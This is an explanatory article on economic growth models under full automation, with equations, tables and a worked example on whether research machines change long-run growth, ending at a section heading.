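# Long-run growth under full automation: how much forecasts depend on machines in research

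## Growth models and the place of machines in research

Growth economics studies why output rises over decades and what determines how fast. In the United States, income per person has grown by roughly 2 percent a year for about 150 years. Economists try to explain this growth with growth models, small systems of equations that link an economy's output to its machines, workers and technical knowledge. More recently they have applied the same equations to full automation, a hypothetical economy in which machines can do every essential task. Under partial automation, at least one essential task always needs a person.

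Forecasts for highly automated economies range from stagnation to growth that accelerates without end. They differ partly because they rest on different assumptions about research. Some models assume that only people produce new ideas, while others add research capital (called R&D capital in the growth literature), meaning the machines, laboratory equipment and computers used in research. A few equations show why this choice could matter.

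### Output, machines and substitution

A production function gives the output an economy gets from its inputs, usually capital K (machines, buildings, equipment) and labour L. Economists normally assume constant returns to scale, meaning that adding an identical factory and workforce to the first doubles output. Doubling only the machines raises output by less, because the same workers must attend to twice as many.

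Capital builds up out of output Y:

change in K = s·Y − δ·K

Here s is the share of output that people save and invest, and δ is the share of machines that wears out each year. Suppose the workforce and technology stay fixed, and each additional machine adds less output than the last, with the gain shrinking towards zero. Wear rises in proportion to the number of machines, so replacing worn-out machines eventually absorbs all investment and growth stops.

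If output is proportional to machines, Y = a·K, growth continues forever at the rate s·a − δ, where s is the share of output saved and δ is the share of machines that wears out each year. With saving of 25 percent, 0.4 units of output per unit of capital and 5 percent wear, output grows 5 percent a year without any new technology.

Which case an economy resembles depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input replaces another. If labour becomes 1 percent dearer relative to machines and firms respond by using 2 percent more machines per worker, the elasticity is 2. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, work with a standard formula that covers the whole range. With equal weights on the two inputs it reads:

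Y = (½·K^ρ + ½·L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where the elasticity equals 1/(1 − ρ)

If one unit each of capital and labour produces an output of 1, the effect of adding capital while labour stays fixed depends on the elasticity of substitution between them. With an elasticity of 0.5, output rises to 1.98 with 100 units of capital and 1.9998 with 10,000, and it can never exceed 2. With an elasticity of 2, the same amounts of capital raise output to about 30 and about 2,550. Both inputs are essential when the elasticity is below one, and the scarcer one limits output, but above one, growth can continue by adding machines alone. An elasticity of exactly one gives the Cobb-Douglas function, in which a 1 percent rise in an input always raises output by a fixed percentage.

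Trammell and Korinek put today's elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at no more than one. If they are right, machines alone could not have sustained modern growth. Growth also required technology that made each worker more productive, by about 2 percent a year in the developed world.

### Where new technology comes from

For a long time economists simply assumed a rate of technological progress. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, made progress the product of paid research. Romer argues that because any number of people can use an idea at the same time, doubling every input, ideas included, more than doubles output. In his example, a firm spends 10,000 engineering hours designing a 20-megabyte disk drive. It can double its output of storage by adding a second factory and workforce, with no further design work. If it had spent 20,000 hours and arrived at a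 30-megabyte design, twice the factories and workers would have produced three times the storage.

The equation for how much new technology a given research effort yields is the idea production function. Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, writes it in its plainest form:

Ȧ = ν·L_A·A^φ

A is the stock of ideas, Ȧ the number of new ones per year, L_A the number of researchers and ν a constant. The spillover exponent φ measures how strongly existing knowledge helps or hinders the discovery of more. A positive φ means that researchers stand on the shoulders of their predecessors. A negative φ fits a fishing pond, where the easy catches go first and each new one takes longer. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of knowledge:

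Ȧ/A = ν·L_A / A^(1−φ)

If the number of researchers is constant and φ equals one, the denominator is 1 whatever the stock of ideas, and knowledge grows at the steady rate ν·L_A. If φ is below one, the denominator rises as ideas accumulate, and growth slows. With φ at zero, for example, a team that starts with 100 ideas and adds two a year grows its stock by 2 percent at first, by 1 percent after 50 years and by half a percent after 150. With φ at −2, growth falls to an eighth of its earlier rate each time the stock doubles. Growth slows even for φ between zero and one, where old ideas make researchers more productive, but not by enough to keep the growth rate steady. Whenever φ is below one, knowledge keeps accumulating, but its growth rate falls towards zero. If φ is above one, the growth rate rises even with a fixed number of researchers.

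Romer chose φ = 1 and acknowledged that "unbounded growth is more like an assumption than a result of the model". One reason he gave for the choice was that, in 1990, he saw no evidence in recent history that research opportunities were running down.

Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, found a conflict with the data. If φ equals one, more researchers should mean permanently faster growth, and the records of industrial economies show no such thing. Jones's modified model ties long-run growth to population instead. The reasoning takes three steps. With φ below one, growth stays constant only if the number of researchers rises as fast as A^(1−φ). If researchers multiply at rate n, knowledge must therefore grow at

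g = n / (1 − φ)

When growth is above this rate, the denominator grows faster than the number of researchers and growth slows; when it is below, growth speeds up. Researchers cannot outnumber the population, so n must eventually equal the population growth rate. If the population is constant and φ is below one, long-run growth is therefore zero.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the evidence that most economists now cite against φ = 1. It defines research productivity as the growth rate of technology per researcher, which would be constant if φ were one. In the 2017 working-paper version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues report that aggregate US research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen 41-fold, or about 5 percent a year. Most of that fall is due to research effort rising without a matching rise in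 the growth rate.

Critics of the earlier aggregate evidence pointed out that a larger economy spreads its researchers over more products, so research productivity might be stable within each one. Bloom and colleagues therefore measured it within narrow fields. Doubling the density of computer chips took 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s. Research productivity for seed yields fell by about 5 percent a year. Research productivity also fell in more than 85 percent of the firms they examined.

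This is strong evidence that φ is below one, but much weaker evidence of how far below. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, derives a φ of about −2 from the aggregate data and about 0.8 from the chip data, and these values imply very different long-run growth rates.

### Who does the physical work of a laboratory

The equations so far include researchers and ideas but no laboratory equipment. Romer left it out on purpose. It seemed plausible that research relies more on knowledge and skill than manufacturing does, and Romer made the extreme assumption that research uses nothing else because this made the model solvable by ordinary algebra. Taken literally, the assumption means either that laboratories involve no physical work or that researchers do it without equipment and at no cost. Romer added that a milder assumption would "presumably" leave the basic dynamics unchanged.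 That may be right for an economy in which people do most of the thinking and much of the physical work, but it is far more doubtful under full automation.

Romer had soon co-written an alternative. Rivera-Batiz and Romer (1990), in *Economic Integration and Endogenous Growth*, compare the researchers-only equation with one in which research uses the same inputs as manufacturing, in the same proportions. Their examples of the added equipment are personal computers and oscilloscopes. This is the lab-equipment model. An economy that gives up one unit of goods gets a fixed number of new designs in exchange, so one can treat research as spending a share of final output:

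Ȧ = α·s_R·Y

where s_R is the share that goes to research and α is a constant. The equation has no spillover term. Existing ideas do not directly help anyone find new ones, which looks like the case φ = 0, and one would expect growth to slow. It doesn't, because output itself depends on knowledge. When the stock of ideas doubles, output in the long run doubles too, and so does the research budget. Twice the budget buys twice as many new ideas, and the growth rate stays where it was. A constant population can thus sustain constant growth.

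In the lab-equipment model, the same mix of people and machines does the physical work of research and of factory production. Even without automation, adding unskilled workers therefore raises the growth rate in this model, whereas it does not change the growth rate in the researchers-only model. Automating production in the lab-equipment model also automates research. Rivera-Batiz and Romer offered both models as cases simple enough to solve, not as complete descriptions of research.

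A third approach treats research capital as an input of its own. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, point to the distance between Galileo's telescope and the Very Large Telescope, or to the Large Hadron Collider, as evidence that research equipment is a stock that societies build up over many years. Purpose-built machines do much of the physical work here, researchers do the rest, and how well one can stand in for the other is a separate question from how well machines replace workers in a factory. In Cobb-Douglas form, with spillovers included, the idea production function becomes

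Ȧ = ν·A^φ·K_R^β·L_A^(1−β)

K_R is research capital and β is its weight. Adding this term changes the long-run growth rate of knowledge from n/(1 − φ) to n/(1 − φ − β), if research capital grows as fast as total output and output growth equals knowledge growth plus population growth. The table uses population growth of 1 percent a year and an illustrative β of 0.3.

| Spillover exponent φ | Long-run growth, researchers only | Long-run growth, with research capital |
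|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 5.0% |
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| −2 | 0.33% | 0.37% |

The same machines more than double long-run growth in the first row but barely change it in the last. The effect of research capital depends on φ, which is a problem because estimates of φ vary widely. When φ and β add up to one, growth continues even with a constant population, as in the lab-equipment model.

The table's figures also assume an elasticity of substitution of one between researchers and their machines, but Growiec and colleagues estimate 0.7 to 0.8. If the elasticity is below one, a shortage of researchers eventually limits how much additional machines can add to research. Long-run growth then falls to the rate in the researchers-only column, unless new technology also makes each researcher more productive.

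"Machines in research" can refer to mechanisation or automation. Mechanisation means that machines take over physical work from people, as when a centrifuge replaces a hand-turned rotor. Automation means that they take over cognitive work, as when a program decides which compound to test next. An observatory can be full of equipment without being automated if people still decide where to point the telescope. Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024), in *Hardware and Software*, measure the two separately for the American economy. They define hardware as whatever performs physical action, whether bodies or machines, and software as whatever supplies the instructions, whether minds or code. Between 1968 and 2019, machines made up a growing share of hardware, and digital code made up a growing share of software.

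### The limit and the path

The formulas above give the limit that an economy's growth rate approaches over time. The rate can be very different along the way. In the example of the fixed team with φ at zero, the limit is zero, but the stock of ideas is still growing by about 0.7 percent a year after a hundred years.

In Jones's 2021 model, population growth accounts for all growth in the long run, but only about 20 percent of American growth since 1950. The rest came from longer schooling, a better match between people and jobs, and a rising share of people in research. None of these can continue forever, because each has an upper limit. By this account, the United States has grown faster than its long-run rate for over fifty years, and a forecast made in 1950 using that rate would have badly underestimated growth over the next seven decades.

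Research capital can therefore speed up growth for generations without changing the long-run growth rate. This can happen when the elasticity of substitution between researchers and equipment is just below one and new technology does not make the researchers themselves more productive. Whether machines in research "matter for growth" thus depends on whether the question is about the long-run rate or the growth before it is reached, and over how many years.

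In the lecture slides *Hardware, Software, and the Future of Economic Growth*, Growiec (2025) asks how predictions of long-run growth depend on whether machines take part in research. One can ask the same about the path of growth and about the chance of explosive growth, meaning a growth rate that keeps rising. To test this, one can run a model with and without research capital, hold everything else fixed, and see which forecasts change. Growiec concludes that the long-run growth rate of a fully automated economy is the same in both cases.

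## The view that research machines stop mattering once production is automated

Growiec argued in *What will drive global economic growth in the digital age?* (2023) that research drives growth only as long as people are the scarce input. This may seem odd at first, because better instruments and faster computers help people make discoveries, and research capital raised the long-run growth rate in the formulas above. Growiec's reasoning is that an economy short of workers needs new ideas to make each of them more productive. If machines can do every essential task in production, the economy can build more machines instead, and research will "lose its prominence" as the source of growth.

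### Hardware and software in the factory and the laboratory

Growiec starts from physics. Making anything takes both physical action and instructions, so output Y depends on hardware X and software S:

Y = F(X, S), with X = F₁(K, L) and S = F₂(H, Ψ)

Hardware combines machines K with human physical labour L, and software combines human cognitive work H with digital code Ψ. Hardware and software cannot replace each other, so their elasticity of substitution is below one. Digging a trench, for example, requires both instructions and either an excavator or a person with a shovel. Within hardware, the elasticity is above one because machines and people can do the same physical work. Within software, it depends on how far automation can go. If machines can do every essential cognitive task, people and code are substitutes. If even one such task always needs a person, the elasticity is below one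 and human cognitive work limits output.

The two kinds of software grow in different ways:

H = A·h·N and Ψ = A·ψ·χ·K

Here A is technical knowledge, h the average skill of N people, ψ the quality of the algorithms and χ the share of machines that can run programs. Human cognitive work grows with the number of people. Digital software grows with the number of computers, since copying a program costs almost nothing. Knowledge multiplies both, because people and computers can use the same instructions.

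The model assumes that knowledge does not multiply hardware, and its results depend heavily on this assumption. In a follow-up, *Industry 4.0?*, Growiec defends it on the grounds that better hardware gets more physical action from the same energy, which thermodynamics limits. Without such a limit, progress that improves machines could make the growth rate keep rising.

Research has the same structure as production. New ideas arrive at the rate Ȧ = Φ(X_R, S_R), where X_R includes research capital and the manual work of laboratory staff, and S_R includes researchers' mental work and research code.

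### Why output becomes proportional to machines

Suppose that the population is constant, machines can do every essential task, and the machine stock keeps growing. Total software is A·(h·N + ψ·χ·K). The human part in the bracket stays fixed while the digital part grows with K, so after a while the human part hardly counts and software is roughly A·ψ·χ·K. Human muscle becomes negligible in the same way, which leaves hardware of α·K, where α is the physical work that one machine does. Since F has constant returns to scale, one can take K outside:

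Y ≈ F(α·K, A·ψ·χ·K) = K·F(α, A·ψ·χ)

The last factor is output per machine. It rises with A toward a limit, a, because a machine can do only so much physical work however good its instructions are. Output therefore approaches a·K, and with a saving rate s and wear rate δ, growth approaches the rate at which machines accumulate, s·a − δ.

This rate contains no research parameters. The derivation requires only that A keeps growing, at any speed. A fixed team of human researchers is enough, because knowledge keeps accumulating even when the spillover exponent φ is below one. If research machines multiply along with the rest of the economy, knowledge can grow exponentially. In both cases, output per machine approaches a.

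Growiec finds that the result holds under less favourable assumptions about knowledge. If ideas become much harder to find, knowledge grows more slowly than the stock of machines, but it still grows, and the software available to production still grows faster than the hardware. The result also holds if some knowledge is lost or becomes obsolete each year, because a growing stock of research machines produces enough new knowledge to replace it.

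That last result depends on machines doing research. If φ is below one and knowledge decays at a steady rate, a fixed team of people eventually produces only enough knowledge to replace what society forgets. Knowledge then stops growing, and output per machine settles below *a*. Research capital therefore changes the long-run growth rate here, though a numerical example suggests the difference may be small.

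### A worked economy

Let output be Y = K·S/(K + S), which is the substitution formula from the previous section with an elasticity of 0.5, apart from a constant factor. People save 30 percent of output, and 5 percent of machines wear out each year, so the machine stock K grows at a yearly rate of 0.30·(Y/K) − 0.05.

To begin with, people supply all the software, and their number is constant, so S = A. If there are 3.29 units of machines for each unit of A, then

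Y/K = A/(K + A) = 1/(1 + 3.29) = 0.233

growth = 0.30 × 0.233 − 0.05 = 0.02

As long as knowledge also grows by 2 percent a year, the ratio stays at 3.29 and growth stays at 2 percent. Saving more would speed up growth only temporarily, because there would be too few instructions for the additional machines. Even doubling the machine stock would raise output by only 13 percent.

Now let machines supply the software, and let it become unlimited. Output is then equal to K, so

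growth = 0.30 × 1 − 0.05 = 0.25

Between 2 and 25 percent, growth depends on how much software there is for each machine.

| Software per machine (S/K) | Output per machine (Y/K) | Growth of the machine stock | Gain in output from 1% more software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.304 (supplied by people) | 0.233 | 2% | 0.77% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 10% | 0.50% |
| 9 | 0.90 | 22% | 0.10% |
| 99 | 0.99 | 24.7% | 0.01% |
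| Unlimited | 1 | 25% | 0 |

The last column shows why research becomes less important. While people supply the software, 1 percent more of it adds 0.77 percent to output, but once there are 99 units per machine, the same increase adds only 0.01 percent. Research machines can help the economy reach the bottom row of the table sooner, but they do not change the values in that row. If decay kept knowledge from rising above nine units per machine, growth would settle at 22 percent instead of 25 percent.

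The 25 percent figure assumes that each unit of machines can yield one unit of output a year, and it is not a forecast. If each unit yielded 0.4 units of output, the value used earlier for an economy with 5 percent growth, the same saving rate would give 7 percent growth.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, expect growth in the real economy to rise under full automation towards the pace at which computing power accumulates, historically 20 to 30 percent a year. They take that pace from Moore's Law, the long-running exponential improvement in computer chips. But Moore's Law required research to make each chip better, as well as more chips, and Bloom and colleagues found that this research took ever more people. In a model where knowledge improves only software, research does not make hardware cheaper. The estimate therefore relies on research that the model leaves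 out, and the 7 percent above may be as good a guess.

### Automating production compared with automating research

Trammell and Korinek reach a similar view without separating hardware from software. In the 2025 revision of their review, they ask what happens if machines take over production but not research, and then the reverse.

For production, their simplest case makes machines and workers perfect substitutes:

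Y = m·K + b·L

Here m is the output of one machine, or the number of new machines that a machine can build in a year. With L fixed, growth tends to s·m − δ even if m never changes and nobody does any research. An elasticity of substitution above one is enough, even if substitution is imperfect, provided that machines produce more than it takes to replace them. Trammell and Korinek call the acceleration robust because it appears under almost any standard assumptions. They also allow m to rise, which Growiec leaves out of the main model, and growth then does not settle at a constant rate.

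Production can be automated without a sudden fall in the price of robots. Suppose that a robot able to do any job exists but is too expensive to use. Ordinary technical progress raises wages while the robot's price in goods stays the same, so firms eventually start to build robots. In Trammell and Korinek's version, where equipment earns a third of income, this happens when equipment per worker exceeds half the cost of a robot that replaces one worker. If the robot cost a million dollars, firms would start building robots once equipment per worker passed 500,000 dollars.

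Automating research alone has a weaker effect. Suppose that production still needs people, so that output is limited by A·L, while machines do the research. The machine stock grows in line with output, and research effort therefore grows with A·L instead of L. Putting this into the earlier idea production function gives

Ȧ/A = ν·A·L / A^(1−φ) = ν·L / A^(−φ)

The additional technology (A) helps, but not enough if ideas are quickly getting harder to find. Trammell and Korinek use an estimate from Bloom and colleagues that corresponds to φ = −2 if doubling research effort doubles the flow of ideas. Automating research then raises long-run growth from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. With population growth of 1 percent, long-run growth rises from 0.33 to 0.5 percent. With a constant population, it is zero whether or not research is automated.

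Growiec and Prettner are more optimistic and hold that fully automating either production or research would be enough for a large acceleration in growth. By the equation above, the claim about research requires φ to be at least zero. Estimates of φ are −2 from aggregate American data and 0.8 from chip data, so that claim remains unsettled. The claim about production is much safer because it does not depend on φ. In practice, the two kinds of automation may be hard to separate. Trammell and Korinek note that automated research would probably bring forward the machines that can automate production, so a temporary burst of progress could lead to a permanent acceleration.

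Bucci, Prettner and Saadaoui (2025), in *Robotic versus traditional capital complementarity and economic growth*, model production without people. Output comes from traditional capital, such as assembly lines, and robotic capital, such as industrial robots and AI. They find that growth depends on people's preferences, on depreciation and on how easily one type of capital replaces the other in both production and investment. None of these is a property of research. In their account, full automation can be consistent with techno-optimists' hopes, but it does not guarantee high growth.

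Even in an economy without workers, growth depends on the mix of capital, because the scarcer type of machine can be a bottleneck. Suppose output is 4·T·R/(T + R), where T is traditional capital and R is robotic capital. An even split then gives the 25 percent growth of the worked example. Growth falls to 14 percent if investors put 80 percent of capital into one type, and to 6 percent if they put 90 percent into it.

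### Land, energy and minerals

Output can be proportional to machines only if no other input is in fixed supply. Robots need sites, ore and power, and the effect of a shortage depends on how far machines can substitute for these inputs.

A mild version gives land, meaning all natural resources, a fixed 5 percent share of income. In the worked economy with unlimited software, output becomes Y = K^0.95·W^0.05, where W is land. If K and W are equal at the start, growth begins at 25 percent. It is still 16 percent after the machine stock has grown a thousandfold and 10 percent after a millionfold increase, and it reaches zero when the stock is about 3.7 quadrillion times its initial size. Research capital cannot prevent this, because knowledge in Growiec's model improves only software, and better software doesn't relieve a shortage of land. Long-run growth is therefore zero with or without research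 machines.

Trammell and Korinek instead let technology raise the output of all inputs together, land included. If machines grow as fast as output, then

g = g_A + 0.95·g, and therefore g = g_A/0.05 = 20·g_A

where g_A is the growth rate of technology. One percent of technical progress a year thus supports growth of 20 percent. Before automation, with capital earning a third of income, the same progress supports about 1.5 percent.

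If new technology also makes land more productive, the outlook for growth improves, but this weakens the claim that research machines stop mattering. Growth again depends on technology, and a land share of 5 percent multiplies any difference in technology's growth rate by twenty. With φ = −2 and only a fixed number of human researchers, growth in both technology and output fades to zero. With machines in research, the result depends on their weight. A 1 percent rise in technology eventually raises the machine stock by 20 percent. At the weight of 0.3 used in the previous section's table, this adds 6 percent to research effort, twice the 3 percent needed to keep technology growing at the same rate, so growth keeps rising. With a weight below 0.15, it would fade. Even a land share this small can therefore make the role of machines in research decisive.

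The hardest case is a resource that machines cannot replace, where the elasticity of substitution between the two is below one. Output eventually becomes proportional to the resource, however many machines there are, and can then grow only if research gets more out of each unit. Trammell and Korinek show that growth may eventually slow in this case even if machines do all the production and research.

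They doubt that such a limit is near. Natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income, and the share is not noticeably rising. People use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth's surface. The rare-earth metals in electronics occur at low concentrations throughout the Earth's crust, so an economy with enough energy can mine and refine them.

The evidence on income shares is weaker than it looks, for a reason Trammell and Korinek give in a footnote. Other inputs are poor substitutes for energy over short periods but become better substitutes over longer ones. This suggests the resource share has stayed low because people kept inventing ways to use resources better. If so, past research is part of why resources look unimportant now.

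Sunlight's five-thousandfold margin over energy use would also last only about 38 years at 25 percent annual growth, compared with about 430 years at 2 percent, if energy use grows as fast as output.

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, make a similar calculation for waste heat. Nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat, which the Earth must radiate into space. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that heat from sources such as fusion would bring the surface to 100 °C in roughly 10 divided by the growth rate of energy use: 1,000 years at 1 percent a year, 67 years at 15 percent, and by the same formula 40 years at 25 percent. They take the 15 percent from the recent growth of AI's electricity demand and apply it to all energy use, although by their own figure AI used only 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024. The 67 years is therefore too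 short as a prediction from today's trends. On the other hand, 100 °C is a generous limit, since the planet would become unliveable long before its surface got that hot. The calculation fits the worked economy well, because that whole economy grows at 25 percent, not just its data centres.

Growiec and Prettner accept that energy, electricity grids, cooling and the limits of chip miniaturisation could slow growth. They reply that enough investment can remove or get around some of these constraints, and that advanced AI might help by making fusion power practical. They assume in their model that there is always enough energy. This is reasonable for a period of expansion but difficult to defend for the infinitely distant future, which a long-run growth rate by definition describes. Growiec's own appeal to thermodynamics makes the assumption harder to defend. If a unit of energy can produce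 only a limited amount of physical action, a machine stock that grows forever at full use needs an energy supply that grows forever too. The machine accumulation rate makes more sense as the growth rate of an economy that still has room to expand. At 25 percent growth, that room might last a few decades.

### Would people go on saving?

How fast machines accumulate also depends directly on the saving rate. In the example economy, growth falls from 25 percent to 15 percent if people save 20 percent of output instead of 30. Growth is 5 percent if they save 10 percent, the familiar 2 percent if they save 7 percent, and zero if they save 5 percent. Very rich people might see little reason to save 30 percent of their income.

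Trammell and Korinek answer with the standard theory of saving. When machines are very productive, so is saving, and people who give up some consumption now get far more of it later. The theory summarises this in an equation for the growth of consumption:

growth of consumption = (return on saving − impatience)/η

Impatience is the rate at which people discount the future. The parameter η measures how quickly additional consumption loses its value as people become richer. If η is 2, doubling someone's consumption cuts the value of a further unit to a quarter of what it was.

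In the worked example with unlimited software, a machine returns 95 percent a year after wear. With impatience of 2 percent and η at 2, people would choose consumption growth of about 46 percent and save about half of output, well above the assumed 30 percent. η would have to be about 46 for growth to fall to 2 percent, whereas Growiec and Prettner consider 0.7 to 2 the range of reasonable estimates. Those estimates come from economies with ordinary returns, and nobody has observed how people save when capital returns 95 percent. According to Trammell and Korinek, saving can still fall enough to prevent the acceleration if η rises fast enough as people get richer.

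Saving also depends on who receives the income. *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?* (Berg, Buffie and Zanna, 2018) assumes that only capitalists and skilled workers save, and finds that automation is good for growth and bad for equality. If income moves from wages to profits and profit earners save more, total saving rises. In other models in Trammell and Korinek's review, the shift has the opposite effect because impatient retirees own most of the capital.

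Low saving is a serious objection to the forecast of 25 percent growth, but not to the claim that research machines stop mattering once production is automated. If the saving rate s is 10 percent, long-run growth is 5 percent whether or not research uses machines.

### Tasks that only people can do

Under full automation, by definition, no essential task needs a person. The objection is that some essential tasks may always need one, in which case the model describes an economy that will never exist.

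Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, replies that growth does not require the automation of all work. He separates bottleneck work from supplementary work. A task is a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires unlimited growth in either the amount of that task or the gain from one more unit of it. As computing power expands, the economy automates all the bottlenecks, while some supplementary work may remain entirely human. Output becomes a weighted sum of computing power and labour, much as in Trammell and Korinek's equation, and computing power drives its growth. Restrepo writes, in a passage quoted by Fortune (2026), that many of the things people now do for a living "may not be essential for future growth", and that machines may never take them over. This view is compatible with a future in which many people have jobs, provided that those jobs are not bottlenecks.

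People may also keep inventing new tasks, as they did with web development and data science. Trammell and Korinek agree that this makes full automation more distant than a list of today's tasks would suggest. But they argue that people have a finite set of physical and mental abilities, so machines that match all of them can also do any new task a person could do. This argument is convincing about what machines can do, but it does not cover work that customers want a human to do, such as childcare, sport or religious services.

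The effect of work that still requires people depends on where it is in the economy. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which machines build machines unaided, but making consumer goods still requires people. If the elasticity of substitution between people and machines in consumer goods is exactly one and machines have a weight of one third, a machine stock that grows by 25 percent a year raises consumption by about 8 percent a year. If the elasticity is below one, then even if the machine stock keeps growing quickly, consumption ends up growing only as fast as technology makes workers more productive, so research again determines how fast living standards rise.

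Physical work may be an obstacle too. Growiec considers it uncontroversial that machines could do all the physical work in production. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) considers what would follow if they could not do some of it. Moravec's paradox is the observation that skills people find easy, such as grasping and walking, have been unusually hard to give to machines. In the paper's version of Restrepo's model, human labour survives if computing power stays finite and some tasks are expensive enough to automate. With unlimited computing power, it survives only if at least one essential physical task is impossible to automate. The paper assumes that some physical tasks are bottlenecks, but not that any of them is impossible to automate, so it identifies conditions under which Restrepo's conclusion would fail without showing that those conditions hold.

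Growiec and Prettner count management, politics and military command among the tasks that an economy needs. If people keep making these decisions, human judgement becomes the bottleneck, even if machines could do the job. Full automation in their sense therefore requires people to hand over high-level decisions to AI. They expect competition to push firms and governments to do this, since those that keep slower human decision-makers would fall behind. They also consider the transfer dangerous and probably irreversible, and calculate that a society with realistic attitudes to risk might prefer to go without the technology. Such a society would remain partly automated, and its growth would still depend on technology that makes people more productive.

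## The view that research machines decide growth while some tasks stay human

Growiec argues that, in a partly automated economy, a constant number of researchers can raise people's productivity indefinitely if their stock of research machines keeps growing. He also argues that growth dies out without research machines.

The American economy of recent decades seems to have been partly automated. For 1968 to 2019, *Hardware and software* puts the elasticity of substitution between human cognitive work and digital code at 0.36, well below one. It attributes about 42 percent of output growth to human cognitive work and 28 percent to code. Growiec and his co-authors did not measure these figures directly. They had no earlier estimates to draw on, so they chose values that roughly reproduce average growth, labour's share of income and the pay gap between mental and manual work.

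### The dual growth engine

Growiec (2022), in *R&D Capital*, describes research and the accumulation of research machines as a dual engine of growth. New ideas raise output by making people more productive. Society invests part of the extra output in laboratory machines, which help the flow of new ideas keep pace with the stock of old ones. Growiec finds that this can sustain steady growth without population growth and even under decreasing returns.

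Suppose that machines do the physical work in factories and laboratories, while people do all the thinking. Output and ideas then follow

Y = F(K, A·N)

Ȧ = A^φ·Φ(K, A·N)

N is the number of people, A·N is the software they supply, and Φ is the idea production function before spillovers. Production and research each use a fixed share of the machines and people, and the two functions already include these shares. Both functions have constant returns to scale and an elasticity of substitution below one.

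In Jones's equation, the exponent φ measures the whole effect of existing knowledge on research. Growiec's equation already includes part of that effect in the term A·N, through which knowledge makes researchers' thinking more productive, so its φ measures only the rest. When human thinking limits research, the flow of ideas in Growiec's equation is proportional to A^(1+φ), so Growiec's φ = 0 corresponds to Jones's φ = 1. The empirical estimates of φ use Jones's definition.

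With φ = 0, dividing the flow of ideas by A and the growth of the machine stock by K gives

Ȧ/A = Φ(K/A, N)

K̇/K = s·F(1, N·A/K) − δ

A higher ratio of machines to knowledge (K/A) speeds up research and slows the accumulation of machines. Knowledge and machines therefore grow at the same rate at only one value of K/A, and the economy moves towards that value from either side. This shared rate is the balanced growth rate, and it is always below the machine accumulation rate because each machine has only limited software to work with.

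In the worked economy of the previous section, output is K·A/(K + A), people save 30 percent of it and 5 percent of machines wear out each year. That economy grew by 2 percent because the example assumed that technology did. Now let research produce the technology, at a rate of 0.0261·K·A/(K + A) new ideas a year. The two growth rates become

g = 0.0261·K/(K + A)

g = 0.30·A/(K + A) − 0.05

The fractions K/(K + A) and A/(K + A) add up to one. Writing u for A/(K + A),

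0.0261·(1 − u) = 0.30·u − 0.05, so u = 0.0761/0.3261 = 0.233 and g = 0.02

The economy again grows by 2 percent a year with 3.29 machines per unit of knowledge, but the rate of technological progress is now a result of the model rather than an assumption. If a war destroyed half the machines, the remaining ones would be more productive, and the machine stock would at first grow by 6.4 percent a year while knowledge grew by 1.6 percent. The ratio of machines to knowledge would gradually return to 3.29, and growth would return to 2 percent.

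Growth continues despite decreasing returns because machines and knowledge increase together. One percent more research machines raises the flow of ideas by 0.23 percent, and one percent more knowledge raises it by 0.77 percent. Together they raise it by exactly 1 percent, so the growth rate stays constant. The Cobb-Douglas version in the opening section likewise required φ and the weight of research capital, β, to add up to one. Growiec's equation meets this requirement automatically when his φ is zero.

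Saving now affects long-run growth, but only a little. If people saved 40 percent of output instead of 30, growth would rise from 2.0 to 2.1 percent. Even with unlimited machines, it could not exceed 2.61 percent. Human thinking is the main constraint on research in this example.

### Growth without research machines

In the model without research capital, people do all the physical work of the laboratory by hand. The idea production function becomes

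Ȧ = A^φ·Φ(L, A·N)

where L is the manual work of laboratory staff. As knowledge grows, researchers think more productively, but a fixed number of hands can carry out only so many experiments. Φ approaches a ceiling b·L, where b is a constant, and the growth rate of knowledge approaches

Ȧ/A = b·L / A^(1−φ)

This has the same form as Jones's equation, so technology growth falls towards zero if φ is below one. Production still needs human thinking, so output growth fades too, which economists call secular stagnation. If φ is zero, technology growth that starts at 2 percent halves in 50 years, as in the opening section's example of a fixed team. If φ is 0.5, halving takes 100 years. Growth can stay constant only if φ equals one. The rate is then b·L, which is proportional to the number of people doing manual research work.

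At φ = 0, growth therefore stays at 2 percent forever with research machines and gradually falls to zero without them. This is the clearest case for the view that research machines determine long-run growth.

### Long-run growth in each case

Growiec's *What Will Drive Global Economic Growth in the Digital Age?* covers the other combinations. The table gives the long-run growth rate of output with a constant population and uses Growiec's definition of φ. "Machine rate" means the machine accumulation rate, which is 25 percent in the worked economy. Where the equations appear to contradict the published result, the table shows both.

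| Where machines can do all essential thinking | Research capital | φ = 0 | φ between 0 and 1 | φ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production, with or without research | With or without | Machine rate | Machine rate | Machine rate |
| Research only | With | Published: machine rate. Check: steady, below machine rate | Machine rate | Machine rate |
| Research only | Without | Published: machine rate. Check: fades to zero | Published: machine rate. Check: b·L, up to machine rate |
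| Neither | With | Steady, below machine rate | Machine rate | Machine rate |
| Neither | Without | Fades to zero | Fades to zero | b·L, up to machine rate |

The table's most surprising result is that an economy with research machines and a positive φ ends up growing as fast as a fully automated one, even if it automates no thinking. This follows from the equations, because if knowledge and machines grew at the same rate, Φ would grow at that rate too, and the factor A^φ would make knowledge grow faster still. Knowledge therefore outgrows machines, and each machine ends up with all the instructions it can use, even though people wrote them all.

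This result is hard to believe as a forecast. Industrial economies have combined human thinking with laboratory machines for well over a century, and American income per person has kept growing at about 2 percent a year. The result also conflicts with Growiec and Prettner, who consider a tenfold acceleration possible only under full automation.

### Checking the two published results

The published results for economies that automate only research do not seem to follow from the model. The derivations below are this reference's own check, not a correction by Growiec.

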